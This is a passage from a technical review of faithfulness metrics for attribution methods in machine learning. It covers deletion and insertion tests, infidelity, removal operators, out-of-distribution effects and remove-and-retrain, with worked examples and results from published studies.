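Even a linear model shows the dependence on the removal operator. The model $f(a,b,c) = 3a + b + 2c$ has an output of 9 at the point $(1, 4, 1)$. The gradient scores the features 3, 1 and 2 and ranks them $a, c, b$. Gradient times input scores them 3, 4 and 2 and ranks them $b, a, c$. The table shows the output after each removal, first with every feature replaced by 0 and then with the replacement values $(0, 3.5, 0)$.

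| Attribution | Order of removal | Outputs with replacement values (0, 0, 0) | Outputs with replacement values (0, 3.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $a, c, b$ | 6, 4, 0 | **6, 4, 3.5** |
| Gradient times input | $b, a, c$ | **5, 2, 0** | 8.5, 5.5, 3.5 |

A lower deletion curve is better. With zeros as the replacement values, the curve's average height, including the starting value of 9, is 4.00 for gradient times input and 4.75 for the gradient. With the other replacement values, the average is 6.63 for gradient times input and 5.63 for the gradient. Both tests use the same model, input and attributions, but a different method scores better in each.

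In any linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing $x_i$ by $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. The deletion curve is lowest when features are removed in descending order of this quantity. With zeros as the replacement values, the quantities for the three features are 3, 4 and 2, which are the scores from gradient times input. With $(0, 3.5, 0)$, they are 3, 0.5 and 2, which put the features in the same order as the gradient does. This match is a coincidence, since the gradient does not use the replacement values. Leave-one-out or Integrated Gradients would always produce the lowest curve if it used the same replacement values as the metric.

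Neither set of replacement values is a mistake, because a reader might reasonably want either of the figures they produce. Suppose $b$ is usually about 3.5. Compared with an input of all zeros, the value $b = 4$ accounts for 4 of the 9 units of output. Compared with an input where $b$ has its usual value, it accounts for only 0.5 of the 5.5 units by which the output is higher. The example also shows that the problem remains even when strange inputs can't be the cause, because a linear model applies the same weights to every input.

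### The propositions in "Back to the Baseline"

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove general results of this kind for linear models. Their Proposition 3.1 covers a replacement value of zero. It says that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out and a method called RISE all achieve the lowest possible deletion score. RISE blanks out random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. If each pixel is visible half the time and the model has a constant term $\beta$, the RISE score in a linear model is

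$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{RISE}} = \beta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + w_i x_i\Big).$$

Only the last term differs between pixels, so RISE ranks them by $w_i x_i$, as the other three methods do when they also use zeros. Removing the largest contributions first makes the curve as low as possible at every step, which proves the proposition.

In Proposition 3.2, the researcher adds a random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to a feature instead of replacing it. Picard and colleagues state that saliency and SmoothGrad, which both reduce to the weights $w_i$ in a linear model, then achieve the lowest deletion score. As written, the proposition has the wrong sign. The noise averages ½, so adding it changes the expected output by $+w_i/2$, and the output rises wherever the weight is positive. In the example above, saliency's order $a, c, b$ gives expected outputs of 10.5, 11.5 and 12, which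 is the highest possible curve, while the reverse order gives 9.5, 10.5 and 12. In their appendix, Picard and colleagues derive a sum that is smallest when the smallest weights come first, but then choose the opposite order.

The result holds if the researcher subtracts the noise. Saliency's order then gives expected outputs of 7.5, 6.5 and 6, and gradient times input gives 8.5, 7 and 6. If the noise averages zero, the expected output stays at 9 whatever the order, so no method scores better than another. The correction changes which methods come first under the original noise, but it does not affect the main argument. The best order depends on $w_i x_i$ when inputs are set to zero, and on $w_i$ alone when the noise does not average zero.

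### Changes in the ranking on image classifiers

Picard and colleagues then computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a deep convolutional image classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the calculation with several replacement rules: random noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, local changes such as shuffling nearby pixels, and filters that keep only part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the rule. Deletion rankings were similarly unstable on a vision transformer.

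Insertion rankings on ResNet50 changed much less across 11 replacement rules. Picard and colleagues trace this to unnatural inputs and do not consider insertion more reliable. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Picard and colleagues computed this difference for 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement rules and found that its rankings were also unstable. They suggest that it had looked stable because earlier tests left out the rules that remove the most information.

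*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same difference as its main faithfulness metric, but the method it proposes optimises insertion and deletion curves directly. Beating other methods on this metric therefore mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The paper partly addresses this problem by evaluating with two kinds of perturbation and measuring how further choices change the scores. It also runs other tests, including one that adds noise to the network's layers and checks whether the attributions change.

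The experiments on deep networks show that the choice of replacement rule matters, but not why it matters in each case. In a linear model, it matters because the metric and the winning method order the features by the same formula. In ResNet50, the ranking of methods could also change because the network reacts to unnatural images or because some methods are nearly tied. Whatever the cause, if a researcher reports results for only one rule, readers cannot tell whether they would hold under another. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) lists the replacement rule among the basic components of faithfulness metrics and warns that researchers can manipulate such evaluations.

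### The best possible infidelity score

Infidelity may seem less tied to any one method, but it has a best answer that anyone can compute. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, who introduced the metric, derived this optimum themselves. Infidelity is the average squared error of the changes in output that the scores predict, and setting its derivative with respect to the scores to zero gives

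$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,\big(s(x) - s(x - I)\big)\big],$$

provided the inverse exists. This is the standard formula for a linear regression without a constant term. A researcher draws many perturbations $I$, runs the model on each altered input, and fits the regression. No attribution can have lower infidelity for that distribution of perturbations.

For $f = 3a + b + 2c$, the regression returns the weights 3, 1 and 2 under every distribution for which the inverse exists. The distribution matters when the model is curved. In the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the derivative is 0.034 and the effect of setting $x$ to zero is 0.993. If $I$ is always 1, the perturbation sets $x$ to zero, so the score 0.993 has an infidelity of zero and the derivative has an infidelity of 0.92. If $I$ is always 0.01, the derivative predicts a change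 of 0.00034, close to the true change of 0.00035, while the score 0.993 predicts 0.0099, nearly 29 times the true change.

Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods are optimal for different perturbations. Some of these methods report a feature's whole contribution instead of its effect per unit of change, so their scores are the optimal scores $\phi^*$ multiplied by the feature values, or by the distance from the reference input.

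| Perturbation | Optimal attribution |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | Gradient |
| Setting one whole feature to zero at a time | Leave-one-out |
| Setting random subsets of features to zero, with probabilities taken from the Shapley formula | Shapley values |
| Moving the entire input to a fixed reference input | Any attribution whose contributions add up to the total change in output |

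The last row shows that a wrong attribution can get a perfect score. With a reference input of zeros, the model $f = 3a + b + 2c$ has a total change of 9. An attribution that assigns all 9 units to $c$ is perfect on this version of infidelity, although $c$ contributes only 2. Sarpong and Commey point out a similar problem with using the gap between the sum of the scores and the total change as a faithfulness metric. Methods such as Integrated Gradients make this gap zero by design, so they pass automatically.

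In experiments by Yeh and colleagues, which attribution method had the lowest infidelity depended on how the images were perturbed. When they removed random square patches, the attribution that is optimal for square patches had an infidelity of 0.46 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against 1.20 for KernelSHAP and 2.38 for the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the values were 2.27, 5.78 and 15.99. They note that this is "as expected", because the attribution optimises the metric. When they drew the perturbations from the Shapley distribution instead, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity. Shanklin and colleagues therefore treat the distribution of perturbations as part of the definition of infidelity.

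Researchers still rely heavily on infidelity to promote new methods. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) replace the gradient with a "pullback", a modified backward pass that, in convolutional networks, softens the on-off switching of the units. They particularly emphasize infidelity, which they consider well suited to images. On ResNet50, the average infidelity was 83.3 for the gradient and 6.0 for the pullback. The pullback method does not fit the regression described above, so its definition did not guarantee the lower score.

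However, a method whose scores are much too large can lower its infidelity just by shrinking them. Correlation-based metrics ignore overall size, and the results on these were more mixed. When Satkiewicz and colleagues put pullbacks into FusionGrad, a method that averages over noisy copies of the image and the network, infidelity on ResNet50 improved from 58.5 to 10.1, but the correlation between predicted and observed changes worsened from 0.344 to 0.306. The two metrics may also use different perturbations, so the contrast does not prove that size explains the improvement. An attribution of all zeros would be a useful control. Its infidelity is the average squared change in the output, so a method that cannot beat it predicts the changes no better than assuming the output stays the same.

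### Limiting the claim to one removal operator

A defender of perturbation metrics can accept all these results and still argue that deletion is a valid test when a researcher claims only that an attribution finds the words whose deletion lowers the probability fastest. On this view, leave-one-out wins the single-word test fairly, because it directly measures the effect of deleting each word.

Zhou and Shah further support this reply. Any attribution method can be turned into a metric on which no other method scores better, for example by measuring the distance between its scores and those of the attribution under test. In the other direction, a researcher can in principle search for the best attribution under any metric that uses only the model and the input. Sensible and foolish metrics alike therefore have a method that scores best, so the existence of such a method is no reason to reject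 a metric. Ju and colleagues are right that a perturbation metric contains a definition of importance, but this alone does not show that the definition is bad. Critics and defenders also need to justify their views on whether the effect of deletion is the right thing to measure.

The optimal attribution can be useful when the perturbation fits the question. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one model to rely on the image and another to rely on the caption. They asked 16 people to work out from explanations which half the model used. People answered correctly 88% of the time with the attribution that minimises infidelity for removing one half at a time, but only 47% to 53% of the time, about chance, with gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Each percentage comes from only 32 answers. The researchers also knew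 in advance that the answer was one of the two halves and chose the perturbation to match, which is harder to do for an ordinary photograph.

The circularity is therefore harmless for the narrow claim, but in stating that claim the researcher has to specify the removal operator, how many features the test removes and how it combines the results. On Zhou and Shah's classifier, leave-one-out was the best method when they deleted a single word and the fourth best when they averaged over all cut-offs, even though both tests used deletion.

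The narrow claim also makes many comparisons between methods less interesting. If the goal is only to make the probability fall as fast as possible under deletion, LIME's lead over leave-one-out matters little, because beam search beats both in about the time LIME takes. Zhou and Shah checked whether beam search had only exploited the details of its target metric. They used a related measure, the share of words that must be deleted before the predicted label flips, which was 25.2% for beam search and 28.1% for LIME. Beam search also stayed competitive when they added random noise to the rankings. But these checks all deleted words, so they cannot show whether the same rankings would do well with replacement or padding.

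Papers seldom make only the narrow claim. They usually present a win as evidence that a method is more faithful in general, and a result supports that broader claim more convincingly if the method does not share the metric's removal operator. In Zhou and Shah's comparison, Integrated Gradients slightly outscored leave-one-out on a deletion metric, 0.525 to 0.509, even though it never deletes a word. In the experiment by Ju and colleagues, leave-one-out beat HEDGE by 0.378 to 0.324 on AOPC with replacement, although neither method replaces words with likely alternatives. Researchers can produce more evidence of this kind by testing every method with every removal operator in the comparison and separately reporting the results for methods tested with their own operator.

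## Removed features and inputs the model never saw

Even when no method shares the metric's removal operator, the output may fall because the altered input is out-of-distribution, which Zaman and Belinkov consider the main drawback of such tests. The drop has two parts:

$$s(x) - s\big(x^{\setminus S}\big) = \underbrace{\big[s(x) - m_S(x)\big]}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\big[m_S(x) - s\big(x^{\setminus S}\big)\big]}_{\text{response to the altered input}}$$

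Here $m_S(x)$ is the average output over realistic inputs that match $x$ outside $S$. In the film phrase, deleting "tedious" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.40. Suppose that filling the gap with plausible words gives 0.55 on average. Then 0.35 of the drop comes from losing the word and 0.15 from the odd wording of "a sometimes film".

The out-of-distribution effect of removing features can distort the ranking of attribution methods because the methods pick sets of different shapes. Removing the top pixels of a scattered map leaves many small holes in a photograph, while removing those of a compact map leaves one large hole. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masks to a comparison of methods such as Grad-CAM and the gradient to expose this flaw. It concludes that the fall in output reflects both the information in the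 removed pixels and an out-of-distribution effect, which it calls pixel isolation.

### Blacked-out patches in photographs

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named the effect missingness bias and measured it on ImageNet photographs. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, and removed 16-by-16-pixel squares. A convolutional network needs a complete image, so for ResNet-50 they painted the squares black. A vision transformer turns each square into a separate token, so for ViT-S they left those tokens out.

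Blacking out half of the squares at random concentrated ResNet-50's predictions in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread across the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least important squares were removed first, although removing those squares should have little effect. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions had little relation to the original ones, as measured by their distance in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

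Jain and colleagues then tested LIME by removing the top-ranked squares and checking whether the prediction changed. They tried four rankings on each network: LIME's rankings for that network, for a copy trained from a different random start, and for the other network, plus a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own ranking changed predictions fastest, followed by the copy's, and the other two changed few predictions.

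The tie on ResNet-50 has two possible explanations. The black squares may have hidden the difference between a good ranking and a random one, or LIME's ranking may itself have been little better than random, because LIME also blacks out squares to compute its scores. There is evidence for both. Random removal already changed ResNet-50's predictions so quickly that a good ranking could have changed them only a little faster. And when Jain and colleagues computed LIME's scores with eight different removal colours, the top-ranked squares for two colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would.

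Leaving out tokens is not strictly in-distribution either, because the standard ViT-S was trained only on complete sets of tokens. But it disturbs ViT-S much less than black squares disturb ResNet-50, and the size of the disturbance matters more for the test than whether the input is unfamiliar. However, this remedy depends on the architecture and does not help with convolutional networks.

### Five ways to remove a word

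Results in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) cast doubt on Jain and colleagues' remark that words, unlike objects in images, are easy to remove. Hase, Xie and Bansal trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and on SNLI, the source of the sentence pairs in e-SNLI, using ten random seeds for each combination. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random with five operators. Because every operator removed the same words, the researchers took lower accuracy as a sign of a more unusual input.

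The two best operators were blocking the network's attention to the removed words and replacing those words with BERT's or RoBERTa's mask token. Plain deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than blocking attention for RoBERTa on SST-2. For BERT on SST-2, replacing the words' embeddings with zeros was up to 10.5 points less accurate than using the mask token. The fifth operator has a language model fill the gaps with likely words and averages the classifier's outputs. It should produce the most natural text, but it was regularly more than 10 points behind the best operator.

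That last result suggests that accuracy is an imperfect measure of strangeness. If a language model fills "a sometimes ___ film" with "charming", the sentence is fluent, but the label "negative" no longer fits it. When the language model replaces 80% of the words, accuracy can fall because the meaning has changed, even if the classifier classifies the new sentence correctly.

Hase and colleagues also question the usual argument, which they trace to Hooker and colleagues, that unfamiliar inputs make the cause of a drop unclear. They reply that the cause is clear for a single trained model, since replacing the features changed its output. Training on such inputs would produce a different model, which might respond differently.

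Their own objection is that the scores are "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but when an input is unlike anything in that data, the model's output depends heavily on the random starting weights and the designer's settings.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, so each word's leave-one-out score is $f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask})$, but the mask token never appears in training. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained with different random seeds, both give "tedious" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If one copy gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, the word's scores are 0.45 and 0.05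 respectively, even though both copies learned the same thing about the word.

The effect on metrics can be large. Hase and colleagues trained a second set of BERT models on inputs with missing words as well as complete inputs. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness that random search found fell from 55.8 points with the ordinary models to 31.6 with the new ones. On SNLI, the ranking of two attribution methods reversed. Anchors, which searches for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, had a sufficiency of 11.9 on the ordinary models, against 20.0 for LIME (lower is better). On the new models, LIME scored 27.1 and Anchors 31.0. But by Hase and colleagues' own reasoning, the new models are different models, so some of the change may reflect what the new models learned.

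### Where insertion and deletion earn their scores

Picard and colleagues measured strangeness and information removal separately for 11 replacement rules, using more than 20,000 explanations of image classifiers. They measured strangeness as the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and that of the nearest training image, and removal as the drop in the network's raw class scores.

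On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. The output is high at the start of deletion, so most of the area under the curve builds up while the photograph is nearly intact. In insertion, a method scores well by raising the output while most of the image is still filler. Picard and colleagues think insertion rankings are more stable because the metric favours whichever method brings the image close to the training data in the fewest steps.

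Some researchers infer that deletion could be reliable if the replacement rule removed information precisely enough. However, the steps that contribute most of the score may not be those that distinguish the methods. Suppose two attributions have deletion curves of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, 0.8, 0.4. The first two steps contribute 89% and 81% of the totals, but the curves differ only at the third step, where the image is least like those the model was trained on.

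No existing rule both removed information well and kept the images close to the training data. The more information a rule removed, the further the images moved from that data. Many of the fillers were also far from neutral. With most of the rules, the network still confidently predicted some class when nothing of the original photograph remained.

### Filling the gap with realistic content

Infilling is meant to avoid strange inputs by using a generative model to fill the gap with something plausible. For example, *IBO* (2024) proposes using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill hidden regions in microscope images of tissue, because existing removal methods often produce out-of-distribution samples.

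Picard and colleagues object to infilling removed regions with a generator, using the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it first. The rest of the image still shows a dog in a snowy landscape, so the generator fills the gap with snow. The output stays high, and the faithful attribution scores poorly. If the test removes the dog instead, the generator may replace it with more snow, which strengthens the prediction. They conclude that infilling is suitable only if the classifier does not rely on the background, which a test of explanations should not have to assume.

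Better generators would not solve this problem. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and three models compute $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$. All three give the same output on every realistic input. At the point $(1,1)$, a perfect generator given $x_2 = 1$ fills in $x_1 = 1$, so removing the first feature has no effect on any of the models. Replacing $x_1$ with 0 gives outputs of 0, 1 and 0.5, which distinguishes the models, but the input $(0,1)$ never occurs in the data. When features depend on each other this closely, no operator can change one of them alone and stay in distribution.

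The example also limits the argument of Hase and colleagues. The training data cannot determine which of the three models a network becomes, so the random seed may decide it. A developer looking for a spurious feature still needs to know which model the network became, and its outputs can reveal this only on an unrealistic input. The seed's influence is misleading when it comes from the response to the filler, as with the mask token, but here a faithful attribution should report it.

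In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) report some evidence in favour of infilling. They removed random regions of ImageNet photographs and tracked the probability of the original class, assuming that a slow fall indicates a reliable removal method. Diffusion infilling gave the slowest fall. On a vision transformer, its effects were also similar to those of leaving out tokens, which uses no replacement pixels, and the network's internal activations were similar too.

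A slow fall is ambiguous. Blücher and colleagues read it as a sign that the network can still use the rest of the image. Picard and colleagues would read a similar result, in which raw class scores stay high, as a failure to remove information. A generator that restores the removed snow would do very well by the first standard and badly by the second. The match with token removal makes such a failure less of a concern for the average photograph, but does not rule it out for classifiers that depend on the background.

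How strange an input looks to a person is also a poor guide to how a model will respond to it. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks that had been trained differently. When they filled regions of an image with the mean colour, the standard network's confidence fell sharply, but the other network, which had been trained on heavily altered images, still recognised the original class. Filling regions with patches from real training photographs also caused a steep fall in confidence, probably because the patches contradicted the rest of the image.

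Picard and colleagues propose a replacement value that depends on the model but not on the image. They search for a picture that produces no activity in the layer just before the classification:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\Big\| h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $h$ gives the activations of that layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns a set of waves into pixels. The method fixes the strengths $r$ of the waves at their average in natural images and varies only their phases $\varphi$, which keeps the picture's texture fairly natural. The resulting pictures differ greatly between networks. In Picard and colleagues' measurements, these pictures balanced removal and strangeness better than the existing rules did.

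This advantage comes partly from how the picture is found. If the search succeeds completely, $h$ is zero, so nothing in the picture affects the class scores. The distance to the nearest training image is then limited by the training image with the weakest activations, as Picard and colleagues note. The search therefore comes close to optimising both of their measurements when the picture replaces the whole image. It does not guarantee this for a photograph with only a few patches replaced, which is what a deletion test mostly uses. A better balance also does not show that the new value ranks attribution methods more accurately.

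### Deletion and infilling on language models

Basu and Chakraborty examined how far the choice of operator changes verdicts on language models. They kept the top 20% of words and either deleted the others or replaced them with words drawn from other examples, after filtering out many words that give away the label. They call the second operator retrieval infill. With seven models and four tasks, they had 28 results for attention under each operator. A win rate above 55% against random word sets counted as evidence of faithfulness. Changing the operator reversed the verdict in five cases:

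| Model and task | Win rate with deletion (%) | Win rate with retrieval infill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| LFM2, AG News (news topics) | 57.0 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB (long film reviews) | 52.5 | 75.3 |

The fall of almost 44 points on Llama 3.2 is unusually large. Across all 28 cases, the median difference between the operators is about 3 points, and only four differences exceed 10 points. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, because Basu and Chakraborty's confidence intervals extend roughly 2 to 5 points either side of a win rate.

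On Llama 3.2 with e-SNLI, the ranking of attention and gradient does reverse. Attention leads by 86.4% to 83.7% with deletion, and gradient leads by 83.4% to 42.6% with retrieval infill. Attention's lead is within the margin of error, so the results are better described as a near tie with deletion and a wide gap with retrieval infill. (Basu and Chakraborty write that gradient "rises" to 83.4%, but their figures show a slight fall from 83.7%.) A researcher comparing the two methods could report either that they are equally faithful or that gradient is far better, depending on which test they used.

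The ranking also reversed in a smaller test on GPT-2. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted words from 100 SST-2 sentences, attention scored 59.8% and gradient 52.8%. When they replaced the words with a token for unknown words instead, gradient scored 22.0% and attention 12.9%, both far worse than random word sets. Hase and colleagues had found that a special token was one of the least disruptive operators, but they used BERT and RoBERTa, whose original training included mask tokens. GPT-2's training did not, so an operator that works well for one language model can work badly for another.

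Basu and Chakraborty overstate how natural retrieval infill is when they describe it as an in-distribution alternative to deletion. In their own example, it turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an". Infill preserves the length of the text, which may explain why most models had higher win rates with it than with deletion on the long IMDB reviews. But the text is still a jumble, and on short inputs the replacement words may introduce evidence of their own. Either operator could therefore be misleading, so the fall on Llama 3.2 does not prove that deletion had inflated attention's result.

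They recommend reporting both operators and treating the two results as bounds when they disagree. Reporting both is sensible, but an ideal operator's result might not fall between the two. Agreement is stronger evidence, as with Qwen on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate was 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with infill. But both operators leave ungrammatical text, so both results could be wrong in the same way.

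### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues tried to make rankings depend less on how features are removed by changing how the test combines its results. They built 40 set-ups from five types of filler, four region sizes and the two ResNet50 networks, and ranked standard attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most influential regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods that removed the most influential regions first, Integrated Gradients ranked first when patches from training images filled the gaps and last when a diffusion model filled them. Removing the least influential regions first reversed the two results.

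Let $M$ be the average probability of the original class when the most influential regions go first, $L$ the average when the least influential go first, and $R$ the average for a random order. A good attribution has a low $M$ and a high $L$. Blücher and colleagues add the two improvements over random removal, which gives their symmetric relevance gain:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M .$$

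Removing the most influential regions first can improve on random removal by at most $R$, and the opposite order can improve on it by at most $1-R$. If a harsh filler makes the probability fall sharply even under random removal, so that $R = 0.2$, these limits are 0.2 and 0.8. With a gentle filler and $R = 0.8$, they are reversed. The experiments fit this account. The spread between attribution methods increased with $R$ when the most influential regions were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and decreased with $R$ in the opposite order (−0.92).

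The combined score reduced the number of rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. $R$ cancels out of the formula, but this alone cannot explain the improvement, because subtracting the same number from every method's score never changes their ranking. A more likely reason is that the removal order with the wider spread dominates the sum, so the removal order that barely separates the methods has less influence.

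That mechanism does not correct for strange inputs that harm one attribution method more than another. Removing the least influential regions first also produces the same images as insertion. The combined score is therefore the difference between insertion and deletion, which Picard and colleagues found to be unstable across a wider range of replacement rules. It also includes the insertion steps, which are mostly out of distribution.

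The combined score also doesn't remove the advantage a method gains from using the same filler as the test. When Blücher and colleagues filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same filler scored 0.47, and those computed with the mean colour scored 0.40. The best of the other methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, scored 0.35. Shapley values therefore led even without the matching filler, but the match accounted for more than half of their 0.12 lead.

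## Retraining the model and information leaked by the mask

Unfamiliar inputs distort a removal test because the model never learned to handle them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore trained new models on the altered inputs. Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every image in its training and test sets.
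2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of each image's pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture, starting from fresh random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the altered test images.

They repeated this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and averaged five training runs at each level. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution, because removing the pixels that a good attribution selects should remove what a classifier needs to recognise the image.

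ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of complete ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained ResNet-50 still reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network could not use it.

They tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species), with two controls that don't use the classifier: a random ranking and an edge detector. The table shows the percentage accuracy with 90% of the pixels replaced. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those same gradients, unsquared.

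| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete images) | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the three basic methods are no better than random guessing and that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are far better. They write that the basic methods did worse than the random ranking at every level of pixel removal, but in their figures guided backpropagation does slightly better than the random ranking on all three data sets when only 10% of the pixels are removed.

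The sign of the scores explains part of the poor results. A pixel that counts strongly against the class gets a large negative score, so the test removes it last and the new classifier can still use it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which moves such pixels up the ranking, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

### A new model can use other features

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained classifier, not the one that the attributions describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original model used the removed pixels. If accuracy does not fall, either the removed pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information.

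Duplicate features show how this can go wrong. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ always equal the label, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and that $x_3$ is a coin flip. The deployed model outputs $x_1$ and ignores the other two. If the researcher breaks ties at random, ROAR gives these results:

| Attribution | Scores for $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Accuracy with one feature removed | Accuracy with two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
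| Faithful | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 75% |
| Credits the wrong duplicate | 0, 1, 0 | 100% | 75% |
| Splits the credit | ½, ½, 0 | 100% | 50% |

After the first removal, the retrained classifier uses the remaining duplicate. Under the faithful attribution, the next feature removed is $x_2$ or $x_3$ at random, so a duplicate survives half of the time. ROAR gives the faithful attribution the same score as the one that credits the wrong duplicate, and it ranks the one that credits both duplicates higher. A deletion test on the deployed model would distinguish them, because replacing $x_1$ changes the model's output and replacing $x_2$ does not.

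Once the attributions determine which pixels to remove, the original model no longer affects the result. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of the data set.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that attributions can also fail this way without any duplicates. In the proof, two features are independent coin flips and the label equals the first. If a model relies on the second feature and an attribution correctly identifies it, ROAR removes that feature, and a new classifier can still predict the label from the first with perfect accuracy. A rule that always selects the first feature contains no information about the model, but it gets a better score because removing that feature lowers the new classifier's accuracy to 50%.

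Hooker and colleagues suggest testing at several levels of removal, since a sudden drop in accuracy would reveal a set of redundant features. In the example with duplicates, the drop would show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ carry the same information, but not which of them the deployed model uses. They also warn that for a model that ignores some of its inputs, such as a very simple decision tree, a random ranking can score better than the best possible one. They consider ROAR valid for deep networks, where every feature can contribute. If a network relied equally on both duplicates, splitting the credit between them would be faithful. But a network may also rely on one cue, such as the coloured square that Dembinsky and colleagues added to the corner of their images. A faithful map would rank the square first, but once it was removed, the new classifier would learn to recognise the object instead,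 and accuracy would stay high.

Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data has the same weakness. They generated points with 16 features, only 4 of which depended on the label, and removed those 4 last. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as features were removed in this order, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed. They infer that ROAR had correctly identified the ranking as the worst possible and that the test without retraining had given a misleading result.

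However, all 16 features in the formula also contain a large shared disturbance, and the best linear model uses the 12 "uninformative" features to subtract it. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the same noise alone, the best model subtracts the second from the first, so it depends on the second even though that feature alone reveals nothing about the label. The fall without retraining therefore reflected the model's reliance on the 12 features. ROAR did not reveal this reliance because the retrained models could cancel the disturbance using only the 4 informative features. The ranking was the worst possible as a measure of how informative each feature is on its own, but not as a measure of how much the model relies on it.

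### Masks that reveal the class

The new classifier can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can distort scores, using the example of a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR erases it. The new classifier still answers correctly from the position of the grey patch, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

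Rong and colleagues separate the sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and $x'$ the altered image. The mutual information $I(x';C)$ is the number of bits that $x'$ reveals about the class:

$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(x';C\mid M)}_{\text{from the pixels}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{from the mask}} - \underbrace{I(M;C\mid x')}_{\text{correction}}$$

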